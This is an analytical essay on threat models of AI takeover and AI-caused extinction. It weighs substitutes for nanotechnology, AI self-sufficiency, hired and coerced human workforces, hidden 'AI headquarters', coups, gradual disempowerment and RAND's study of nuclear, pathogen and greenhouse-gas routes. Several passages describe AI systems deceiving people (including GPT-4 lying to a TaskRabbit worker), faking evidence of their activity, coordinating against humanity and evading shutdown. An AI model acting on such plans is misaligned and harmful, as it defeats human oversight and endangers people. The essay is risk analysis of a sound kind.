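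Ajeya Cotra calls a system with this independence self-sufficient AI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defined it as a set of AI systems, joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots, that can keep growing its own population without mental or physical work from people. If a plague killed everyone, these systems would keep the power plants running, repair whatever broke, and eventually mine new materials.

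### Which outcome needs which function

Concealment, quick construction and computing power matter for any kind of takeover to the extent that somebody could otherwise stop the AI. The need for the other two functions depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Independence from human labor | Killing faster than humans can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control | Not needed while people keep working | Not needed |
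| Most humans die and the AI survives | Not needed if enough workers survive and obey | Needed if the victims could fight back |
| All humans die and the AI survives | Needed before the last workers die | Needed if the victims could fight back |

The many-paths reply is strongest for loss of control, the outcome that requires the least from a substitute for nanotechnology. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed what an AI would have to get much better at to cause loss of control: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these is a manufacturing capability. The 2023 post also accepts that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, and an AI might manage this by paying them instead.

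AI Impacts, a research group, argued that an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and make the replacement parts. The result would be human extinction without an AI takeover, since no AI would remain to control anything. This could still happen. Some humans kill others and themselves, and an AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival, although it would also have less reason to seize power. But this is a different danger from the one Yudkowsky described, so pointing to it does not defend his argument.

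Extinction does not, however, require killing everyone at the same moment. Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, estimated a 25% chance of extinction if AIs take over. Of that, 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion after the AIs have won, when their factories and power plants might, for example, boil the oceans. In the cases where industrial expansion does not cause extinction, he gives the violence of the takeover itself only about a 5% chance of doing so. On these estimates, most of the extinction risk comes after people have lost the ability to fight back, so it hardly matters how quickly they die.

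Greenblatt also expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people while taking over, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. But sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period, and an AI that lacks independence has reason to want such allies. Lacking nanotechnology could therefore give an AI reasons both to kill more people and to spare them.

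### Why a pandemic is not a substitute

During the 2023 dispute about biological materials, a participant suggested that Yudkowsky stop talking about the strength of molecular machines and talk instead about engineered pandemics, which more people find believable. Yudkowsky declined, writing that pandemics are not a "locally valid substitute step" in his larger argument. He explained that a superintelligence needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense for it to kill the people who keep its computers turned on. Nanotechnology was therefore more than an example of a way to kill people in his argument.

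Yudkowsky wanted that step to involve something like repurposing algae. He described algae as microscopic, solar-powered factories that already copy themselves, and imagined an AI using them to build enough computing hardware to run itself after humans had died. He also worried that talk of pandemics would make people think of films in which the heroes defeat the disease.

This concession is significant because it comes from the person whose scenario the many-paths reply is usually used to defend. Defenders who want to keep the conclusion that everyone dies and the AI carries on cannot answer a refutation of nanotechnology simply by naming another weapon. The objections to diamond don't apply to the algae proposal, since algae exist. But nobody has made algae build computers, so the objection about trial and error applies almost unchanged.

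Other participants proposed more ordinary substitutes. One had sometimes told skeptics a story in which an AI lets most people die but keeps a small workforce alive and dependent on it, to maintain its hardware and start building a new industrial base. The participant had told it to fewer than ten people and thought they found it more convincing than nanotechnology.

An AI with a coerced workforce still depends on human labor. It can postpone independence for as long as it can control the workers and they can keep its machines going. AI Impacts saw a difficulty with a similar idea: the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, and much of the knowledge behind advanced chips exists only in the heads of engineers in different parts of the world. Coercing or persuading all of them seems harder than winning over a few people chosen for their obedience. A small workforce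 might keep existing computers running for years, but it would probably lack people who knew how to make new ones, and the AI would have to solve that problem before the old ones wore out.

Another participant proposed that conventional robots, with somewhat better planning and control, could sustain an AI after a pandemic. Yudkowsky called this false because existing robots under moderately smart control could not rebuild a collapsed world economy, though one well-directed algae cell could. The participant answered that an AI would not need most of that economy, which provides people with food, housing, health care and entertainment, but admitted not knowing basic figures such as how quickly data centers wear out their hardware. Yudkowsky then said he rather expected that a superintelligence, as opposed to a moderately smart system, could rebuild an economy with existing robots.

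Yudkowsky thinks there is a substitute for nanotechnology at this step, but that only a superintelligence could use it. An AI with weaker tools needs more intelligence to make up for them. The substitute is therefore open to the broadest objection to nanotechnology, that being smarter stops helping much beyond some point.

### Taking one country first

The 2023 post tried to do without superintelligence as well. Its author observed that many people consider both superintelligence and nanotechnology improbable, and the combination more so, and therefore imagined a world in which neither is possible. An AI could still kill everyone there in three steps:

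1. It takes power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a politician who wins an election, through an electronic system of government, or by a military coup.
2. It builds a large robotic infrastructure in that country, with robots making more robots.
3. It attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

The AI starts with one country because a method that works in a dictatorship may not work in a democracy, and because it would be hard to time takeovers in many places at once. Like nanotechnology, this plan makes the AI independent of human labor. It provides weaker forms of concealment and fast killing, and it largely lacks nanotechnology's quick construction and advantage in computing power.

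The second step is meant to make the AI independent of people. The robots come before the attack, so the plan is consistent with Yudkowsky's point about pandemics. The AI also has an easier task than rebuilding a collapsed economy, because it can use a working country and its workers while the robots multiply. It would still have to protect the new industry during the third step, because a retaliatory strike on its chip plants could make it dependent on people again.

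The post estimates that construction would take about a year, compared with weeks for nanotechnology, and names chip plants as the main difficulty. *One does not simply replace the humans* explains that such projects are slow because the AI has to take control of every stage, including mining silicon, making chips, casting metal and assembling the finished machines.

Even a year looks optimistic, because the post also requires the robotic infrastructure to grow to about the size of the world economy. If it began at 1% of that size, it would have to double between six and seven times, or about once every eight weeks, to finish within the year. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, gives an autonomous robot economy an initial doubling time of about a year, even with superintelligent AIs running the factories. The 2023 post's scenario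 has no superintelligence. With one doubling a year, the same growth would take more than six years, though trade with humans and better designs would shorten that time.

Concealment is difficult for anything so large. In the post's scenario, the AI rules through human puppets and puts much of its industry underground, giving up sunlight as an energy source. The post concedes that hiding the industry "could be difficult". The participant who doubted that biology could produce graphics processors fully expected robotic factories to work, but thought almost everyone would notice the robotic security guards and draw the obvious conclusion.

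Practicing would also expose the AI. AI Impacts pointed out that an AI that has never run a chip supply chain cannot be confident that it can, so it would have to test its skills before killing anyone. People could detect an AI making semiconductors much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals.

But the AI may not have to hide its factories if people want them. In AI 2027, the United States and China set up special economic zones in which AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, displaced workers come for the high salaries, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The AI builds all this openly while concealing its intentions. It waits until 2030 to attack, when human labor barely matters and it has captured governments and the media.

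This restores much of the concealment that robots seemed to lose, but only if people go on trusting a misaligned AI for years. The scenario shows how people could lose that trust. Safety researchers collect evidence against an earlier model, somebody leaks their memo to the press, and an oversight committee votes only 6 to 4 to keep using the model. In a second ending, the company slows down instead and humans stay in control.

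Killing everyone quickly also becomes less certain. The post's scenario uses several kinds of weapon to reach everyone, along with a surprise strike on whatever other countries could use to retaliate. Those countries would have had a year or more to notice something and prepare.

Commentators disagree about how much preparation could achieve. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted and answered an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who doubted that the biological attack at the end of AI 2027 would go so smoothly. Buterin estimated that cleaner air, immediate testing and stronger immune defenses could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. These measures would not guarantee a human victory, but a good chance that the attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI that was already powerful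 and had a lot to lose. They would work only if the AI does not control the local authorities in charge of physical security, cannot disable all their systems at once by hacking, and has not talked people out of defending themselves.

Kokotajlo agreed that reality would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single blow. He still thought that a deceptive superintelligence would have the advantage once its developer and the US government trusted it, because it could sabotage the defenses or prevent anyone from building them. That answer fits AI 2027, where the AI has captured the institutions that would defend against it. It fits the one-country plan less well, because there the other governments are still independent when the attack begins and the AI is not superintelligent. Buterin's objection therefore seems stronger against the one-country plan, even though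 that plan was supposed to require fewer miracles.

Finally, the robots give their AI no special advantage in computing, because its rivals can also make more chips. The post accepts that other AIs might use the delay to take over other countries, leaving two or more AI powers. It suggests that the first AI could slow them down by hacking.

AI 2027 handles the problem of rival AIs by having the American and Chinese systems secretly agree to work together against humanity. In the comments on Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to do this. Another commenter suggested that one of them might do better by siding with humans in return for a large share of all future resources. A third replied that humans could neither verify nor enforce such a deal. Cooperation among the AIs would remove the need for one to be far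 ahead of the others, but the takeover would then depend on that cooperation.

### One tool or several

A defender can replace nanotechnology with another single tool that supplies everything the outcome requires, or with several tools that together supply it. In the many-paths reply, both count as additional alternatives. But a path that combines several tools is a conjunction, because all its necessary parts have to work.

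For the one-country plan to work, the AI must take over a country, build a self-sufficient robot economy there, and then succeed in attacking the rest of the world. The plan's chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each of these were 50%, the plan would have a 12.5% chance. Nanotechnology also has to pass several stages, from design to manufacture to release, but a single working replicator would then supply most or all of the five functions together.

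Alternatives within a stage raise the chance of completing that stage only. Suppose an AI has three independent ways to take a country, each with a 40% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 78%. Suppose the same is true of the final attack, but the AI has only one way to replace human labor, also with a 40% chance. The whole plan then has about a 25% chance. Adding more weapons and political schemes can't raise the total above 40%, because none of them replaces human labor. This limit applies to human extinction with a surviving AI. If the outcome in question is loss of control, the AI may not need to replace human labor.

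A defender of the many-paths reply also cannot add up what the separate tools supply, because one tool can undermine what another provides. Building robots in large numbers makes an AI easier to notice. A pandemic that comes too early kills workers whom the AI still needs, and a nuclear war can wreck the industry that was supposed to replace them.

None of this makes an assembled path less likely than nanotechnology. Three steps with a 50% chance each are together more likely to succeed than one invention with a 5% chance, which is roughly why the 2023 post avoided nanotechnology. Multiplying the odds of each stage can also mislead, as Yudkowsky warned, if we forget that success at an early stage should raise our estimate for the later ones. An AI able to take over a country without anyone finding out is probably good at other things too. An AI that works in stages can also wait for better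 odds before it commits. In AI 2027, the AI could plausibly launch a coup in late 2027, but holds back because people could probably still shut it down.

A path assembled in stages gives people more chances to interfere, over a longer time. The 2023 post pointed out that the functions of nanotechnology are also weak points, since shutting down DNA synthesis laboratories or developing ways to detect nanomachines could make an attack less effective. An assembled path has more of these weak points. Tom Davidson, commenting on Buterin's essay, thought that if the physical build-up takes years, defenders whose AI is six months behind might still keep up. Kaj Sotala was right that blocking one pathway is not enough when an AI has several complete ones. But where robots, weapons and political control are parts of the same path, people need to block only one part that the AI cannot replace.

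## Takeover through human labor and existing institutions

An AI that wants control but does not require human extinction can leave the physical work to people. Companies already run factories and governments already command armies, and both act on instructions from whoever holds the money or the office. Hiring, persuading and advising people require no untested hardware, so the objection that new machines need years of trial and error hardly applies. It is unclear how an AI would get enough people to serve it, and what would stop everyone else from switching it off.

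### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In a 2022 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that AIs no more intelligent than people could take over. He supposes that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity and considers whether they could win, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that each AI has no body but can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer.

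Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, and Karnofsky used this difference to estimate how many AIs there would be. If training takes K arithmetic operations and a running copy needs r operations per second, the computing power used for training could supply K/r seconds of work. Karnofsky set K at 10^30 and r at 10^14, based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, an attempt to forecast how much computing such an AI would need. The result is 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

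These inputs were forecasts. Karnofsky placed the first such system around 2036, which he considered soonish, and his value for K, 10^30 operations, was about ten times the computation available by then in Cotra's central estimate. At 2021 prices, a training run of that size would have cost about $10 trillion. By late 2026, AI models work in teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so 2036 no longer looks early. But the largest training runs outsiders had estimated by 2025 were over a thousand times smaller than 10^30 operations. A smaller K means proportionally fewer copies, so if 10^27 operations were enough, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies running for a year.

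Karnofsky's value for r may also be too high, which would raise the number of copies again. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, needs about 350 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). At ten tokens a second, that is about a thirtieth of his figure, which raises the estimate from 300,000 copies to about 9 million. A larger model would need more operations per token. The initial workforce could be anywhere from the staff of a large company to the population of a large city, without counting the data centers that companies have since built to serve customers.

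*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, objected that a model also has to fit in memory. Its example was GPT-3, which it supposed OpenAI had trained on 1,024 processors for 34 days. If computing speed were the only limit, those processors could run roughly 100,000 copies, each producing a token a second. But the model takes up 350 gigabytes and each processor holds 32, so only about 90 copies fit at once. The essay allowed for a hundredfold improvement from compression and greater efficiency, which still leaves the number far below several hundred million.

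Memory is a limit that Karnofsky left out, but the count of 90 is misleading because operators routinely run many conversations at the same time through one loaded copy of a model, and each conversation can be a separate job. Each conversation needs some memory of its own, so memory still limits the number of jobs, but that number can be far larger than the number of loaded copies.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* accepted the core of Karnofsky's conclusion anyway, though it gave the scenario a lower probability. It argued that a single system would be enough if it could do any mental task that a living person can, 100 times faster, with perfect memory and better planning. Karnofsky, by contrast, relied on large numbers of AI systems to avoid assuming superhuman ability. A critic who doubts that extra intelligence brings much extra power therefore has less reason to fear the single system than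 several million ordinary human-level ones.

### Money, allies and a headquarters

Karnofsky argues that a large population of AIs could acquire resources by earning money, since each might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, software engineer or trader. They would use their income to buy or rent more hardware, and their research would make that hardware more efficient. Their population could reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

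This growth would probably be slower than he suggests. Traders and engineers earn a lot partly because they are scarce, and 100 million more of them would push down their pay. A new drug or machine needs prototypes, trials and regulatory approval before anyone buys it, and somebody has to organize all the new employees. But a takeover may not require so much wealth. An AI could rent servers and pay a few thousand people with the income of a medium-sized company.

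People could still switch off the servers of AIs that had money, so the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories. They could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or a sincere promise of better treatment once AIs are in charge. The AIs would supply inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names. Because the headquarters would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it hard to detect the danger or respond to it. Alternatively, the AIs might stay on their employer's machines and fake the evidence of what they were doing. A headquarters that kept growing could acquire enough weapons and allies to make others hesitate to attack it, as many small countries have.

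The last step is the least convincing. Criminals use shell companies to hide ownership from the police, and a building full of servers that trade shares looks like any other data center, but a weapons factory attracts more attention. Small countries also deter attack partly through alliances and recognized borders, which a private site would lack. Registering property in human names could plausibly hide the early stages, in which the AIs make money and copy themselves, but it would offer little protection once they began to arm.

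Keeping AIs scarce would not necessarily prevent this. If people used only a small share of the world's computers for human-level AI, a single AI that escaped human control would have little competition for the rest. Karnofsky imagines it recruiting a few allies and renting servers until those allies were running a huge number of AIs. In his scenario, the operation would look to outsiders like a group of people with a trading strategy.

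### Would people work for an AI?

Many of the people would not have to know whom they were working for. In a safety test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Researchers operated the website for GPT-4, so the test showed that the model could tell a useful lie during a small job, not that it could manage a workforce. But much of the labor in Karnofsky's story consists of small jobs that people do for any employer who pays, such as signing a lease or installing a rack of servers.

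*Set Sail For Fail?* applied the same idea to laboratory research. An AI could get money online, invent a human persona, lease facilities and hire staff to run its experiments. The essay conceded that this would be slower than developing technology by thought alone, but said it was possible to do in relative secrecy. Hired labor could therefore also help an AI pursue other paths to takeover, including the slow version of nanotechnology.

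People who would knowingly help an AI take over are harder to find, and the closest evidence on whether an AI could recruit them comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversations, and the AI moved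 it 4.6 points further than the debaters.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

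The AI's advantage thus seems to come mostly from supplying more information in less time. That helps in an argument about policy, but it might not help much in asking someone to break the law for a machine. The donation experiment is closer to recruitment because people gave up real money, though giving to a famous charity is legal, quick and respectable. The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas someone an AI tries to recruit can walk away or call the police. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under enforced exposure, not whether people regard the outreach as legitimate. That limit also applies to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), in which AI models outperformed standard campaign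 advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

Persuading people without their noticing may be harder still. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI argued directly for a position and seems to have gained its advantage by presenting a lot of information. An AI that had to hide its purpose could raise a subject only when it suited the conversation, and would have to leave out many of its arguments. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could gradually convert its users in secret, but not a reason to doubt that it could recruit people openly.

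An AI would not need to persuade most people, however, because it could approach many and recruit the few who agreed. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly join, and one in 1,000 would report the approach. An AI that contacted ten million people would gain 1,000 allies and cause 10,000 reports. Better persuasion would win more allies, but the plan would fail unless the AI also reduced the number of reports. It could choose people who already sympathized with it, or start with innocent requests and ask for more later. None of these experiments measured how well these methods would work.

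### Would many AIs act together?

A common objection to Karnofsky is that if many companies and governments have AI, the others will stop any one of them from bringing down civilization. He answers that this balance of power gives no protection if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate with each other, because the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This is true, but the objection is a reason to doubt that the AIs would coordinate.

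The best reason to expect cooperation is that copies of one model are identical. A training error that makes one copy seek power is probably present in all of them, and they could communicate by ordinary means such as email. But if each copy's goal is for its own task to succeed, two copies with different tasks may compete for the same servers. The copies would all share a goal only if it were about the state of the world, such as AIs being in control.

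Secrecy is also harder for a large group. If each of 300 million copies had one chance in a million of exposing the plan, about 300 would expose it. Copies of the same model do not behave independently, so it could be that nearly all of them would expose it or nearly none would. But they work under different instructions and see different information, and a few exceptions can be enough to make a plot fail.

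Cooperation between different models is even more doubtful. Karnofsky's simplified calculation begins with a single AI system, but by 2026 several companies in the United States and China offer models of similar ability. A plan that needs most of the world's AIs therefore requires systems with different training to trust one another. Lukas Finnveden's view that misaligned superintelligences would probably manage this does not carry over easily to AIs of human ability, which may be little better than people at checking whether a partner will keep a promise. Karnofsky's argument depends more on coordination because it does not assume superintelligence. An AI that can succeed with a few thousand copies of itself and some hired workers avoids much of this difficulty but loses the advantage of numbers.

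Rival governments could also interfere. If human-level AI seemed near, the United States and China would each have reason to treat the other's lead as a threat, and might restrict access to chips, steal designs or attack data centers. That would disrupt the commercial build-up that Karnofsky describes. But governments might also move AI research to guarded sites with their own power supplies, which would be well suited for an AI to use as a base, and a country in second place would be tempted to skimp on safety work. Rivalry between states therefore makes his scenario less likely but doesn't clearly lower the total risk.

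### Seizing a state with human partners

A headquarters would be much safer with a government protecting it, and some people who want to rule might welcome an AI's help. Until now, anyone seizing a state has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and either group can refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even collecting taxes and maintaining order depend on widespread voluntary compliance. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken that check.

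A president could replace officers who might disobey with AI systems that obey whoever is president. The head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army buys. A small group with sole access to the most capable model could use it to plan a coup and break into the computer systems of anyone who might resist. In all these cases a person already wants power, so the AI does not have to want it at the outset.

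The immediate result would be a human dictatorship. If the AI systems seized power and then handed it to the person who had instructed them, that would be some evidence that their developers had made them obedient. But the plotters would have to trust the AI with weapons and administration, and they could not easily use other people to monitor it, since they had turned to AI to avoid depending on people. A misaligned AI could wait until it had that control and then keep power for itself. Human ambition therefore makes takeover easier for an AI that already wants it, but adds much less to the risk of AI takeover if the AI is loyal.

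This path requires more military automation than exists in 2026, when armies still consist mainly of people. Each coup would also secure only one state, and other governments could respond, as they could in the plan to take over a single country first. The path would come closer to global control if that state were already dominant or if similar coups succeeded in several countries.

### Losing control without a seizure of power

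People could also give control away. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning is better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly than goals they cannot. For example, it is easier to find out what will make Bob vote for Alice than to help Bob work out whether he should. As institutions hand more decisions to machine learning, they will pursue measurable goals more effectively, and the measures will drift away from what people care about. A police force could lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, for instance. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they would in fact be getting richer for a while.

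Christiano's second scenario involves systems that seek influence. At first they gain most by being useful and looking harmless. Eventually society becomes so dependent on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and from then on they have less reason to keep behaving well. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. Humans could also lose control without bloodshed, with military leaders issuing an order and finding that the automated forces ignore it.

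Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of their institutions even if no AI seeks power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to function. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending, which depends largely on wages, accounts for about 70% of it. If AI replaced human labor, most income would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

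They distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of economic influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could last a long time without looking like a disaster. A more useful test of whether a takeover has happened is whether people could still replace the AI systems without intolerable losses. If they could not, their formal authority would give them little control.

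Two related accounts describe how AI could cause a catastrophe without taking over. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, similarly argues that interacting harms could together do far more damage than each would separately, and explicitly assumes a world without AI agents that want to conquer it. A collapse that leaves nobody in control is not an AI takeover, so a defender who answers a refutation of nanotechnology with these scenarios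 is defending a different conclusion.

Gradual disempowerment is closer to a takeover because AI systems end up making the decisions. In the formula for the many-paths reply, it belongs outside the brackets, as a separate way for T to be true:

T = (C and (P1 or P2 or ... or Pn)) or G

People might lose control through gradual delegation to AI. Refuting nanotechnology does not make this less likely, and neither does showing that no AI will ever want power. But this possibility does not support the claim that an AI that did want power could win a conflict with humanity.

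The likelihood of G depends largely on how people would react. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. In his view, they describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organized against technologies or changed how they were used. He adds that people respond to what they believe AI means for them as well as to its actual effects, so fear could cause a major conflict before the technology arrives.

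The charge is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate to stop the process. Their answer is that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth. Christiano likewise expects some states to slow down, and then to fall behind economically and militarily. These are reasons to think resistance might fail, but they don't show how much resistance would be enough. A firm that keeps people in charge loses business only if the law lets its rivals do otherwise, and governments have banned profitable practices before. Competition between countries is harder to restrain, because each would want proof that the others were keeping to the same rule. People would also keep some bargaining power as long as farms, power stations and chip plants needed human workers.

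## Takeover through existing weapons and computer networks

An AI with money, hired workers and friendly officials would still face people who wanted to switch it off. It might stop them with existing weapons and computer networks, so the objection that new machines need years of trial and error would again not apply. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and networked computers control much of the world's electricity, money and transport.

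An AI could use existing weapons and computer networks to kill people, to coerce them with threats, or to disable the defenses they would use against it. Success at one does not imply success at the others. For example, a program that blacks out a city for an evening disables its power supply but kills few people and coerces no one.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and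 dispersed. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate.

They set a strict standard, under which only the death of every human being counted, not the collapse of civilization. They asked whether an AI could succeed and ignored whether it would want to try. In terms of the many-paths formula, they assumed most of C and tested three means of killing, none of which involves nanotechnology.

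Nuclear weapons did not meet the standard. Even if an AI launched every warhead, the explosions could not hit everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Fires in the most fuel-dense places on Earth would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team expected a cataclysm, but one that some people would survive and might rebuild from.

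The result for pathogens was less clear. The team could not determine whether they were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length. Vermeer said that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 of eight billion people alive, a disease would have to kill about 99.99995%. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find a way to kill them too.

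The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. Extra carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move toward the poles. The team called this scenario "a true extinction threat" but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

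Avoiding detection would be one serious obstacle. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported unexplained emissions of about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. If an AI stockpiled 200 megatons of gas and only 1% leaked, the leak would be about 150 times those annual emissions. But the releases had gone on for several years before anyone reported them.

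The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these means:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer wrote that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. The fourth is close to what Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficiency, and it is also why Yudkowsky would not accept a pandemic as a substitute for nanotechnology. The team included it because someone or something would have to pursue the last survivors after the power grid failed. That reason seems weaker in the climate case, since gases already in the air would keep trapping heat with no AI running, although an AI that perished along with humanity would not have taken over.

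Testing each means of attack separately may understate the danger. According to The Sociable, the team acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine them, so that each would have to do less damage, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But a combined attack would require control over more systems, which gives people more chances to notice.

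Overall, Vermeer thought extinction caused by AI was very hard to bring about but not absurd. He opposed halting AI development and recommended smaller nuclear arsenals, restrictions on the most potent gases and better pandemic surveillance.

### Destroying, coercing and governing

A month after the study came out, the Existential Risk Observatory published *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The article repeated the many-paths reply, objecting that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three means. It also argued that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants.

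The ratio is misleading, because German troops had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days. After the surrender, an occupying army stayed and Dutch officials kept the administration running. Over the following year, German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, about one in every 1,100, but Britain, where Germany had no army, fought on. Bombing helped bring about a surrender where soldiers were present to enforce it.

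One commenter objected that the Observatory was unfairly changing the question, since RAND had deliberately studied extinction and not loss of control. The reply was that control makes extinction easy, because whoever rules a population can take as long as they need to kill it. This is a good answer to anyone who finds RAND's results reassuring about the long run, and it fits Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that most of the extinction risk comes after an AI has taken over. But the reply assumes that the AI has already gained control, and the three means RAND studied do not show how it would.

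Threats are a more economical way to use a weapon than firing it, but they have limits of their own. Suppose that defying an AI brings a harm H with probability p, that complying still brings the harm with probability q, and that compliance itself costs c. People who weigh only these costs will comply if:

c < (p − q) × H

If people expect an AI to kill them whether or not they comply, its threat gives them no reason to comply. If it demands permanent control over humanity's future, they would lose an enormous amount by giving in. An AI that threatens to destroy the power grid it runs on will also have trouble convincing anyone that it would follow through. Coercion therefore works best for small demands. In 2021 a criminal group locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and the company paid about $4.4 million. The payment gave the criminals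 no say in how the company ran its pipeline. An AI might similarly extort money or persuade a company to leave some servers running, especially if it posed as a human gang. That would help it survive but would fall far short of a takeover.

Disabling defenses also gains little unless the attacker has a force ready to exploit the gap. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukrainian forces relied on. Russia had an army ready at the border but failed to take Kyiv.

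Governing is harder than using weapons or breaking into networks. A ruler has to get millions of people to do different things every day, find out when they stop, and replace those who refuse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and argue that severity depends partly on how well people preserve their capacity to recover. A nuclear war could destroy that capacity and leave no one in charge. Weapons and intrusion are therefore more plausible as part of a path to takeover, combined with a captured government or an army of robots, than as a path on their own.

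### Breaking into a network

Of the abilities this path requires, computer intrusion has the best evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

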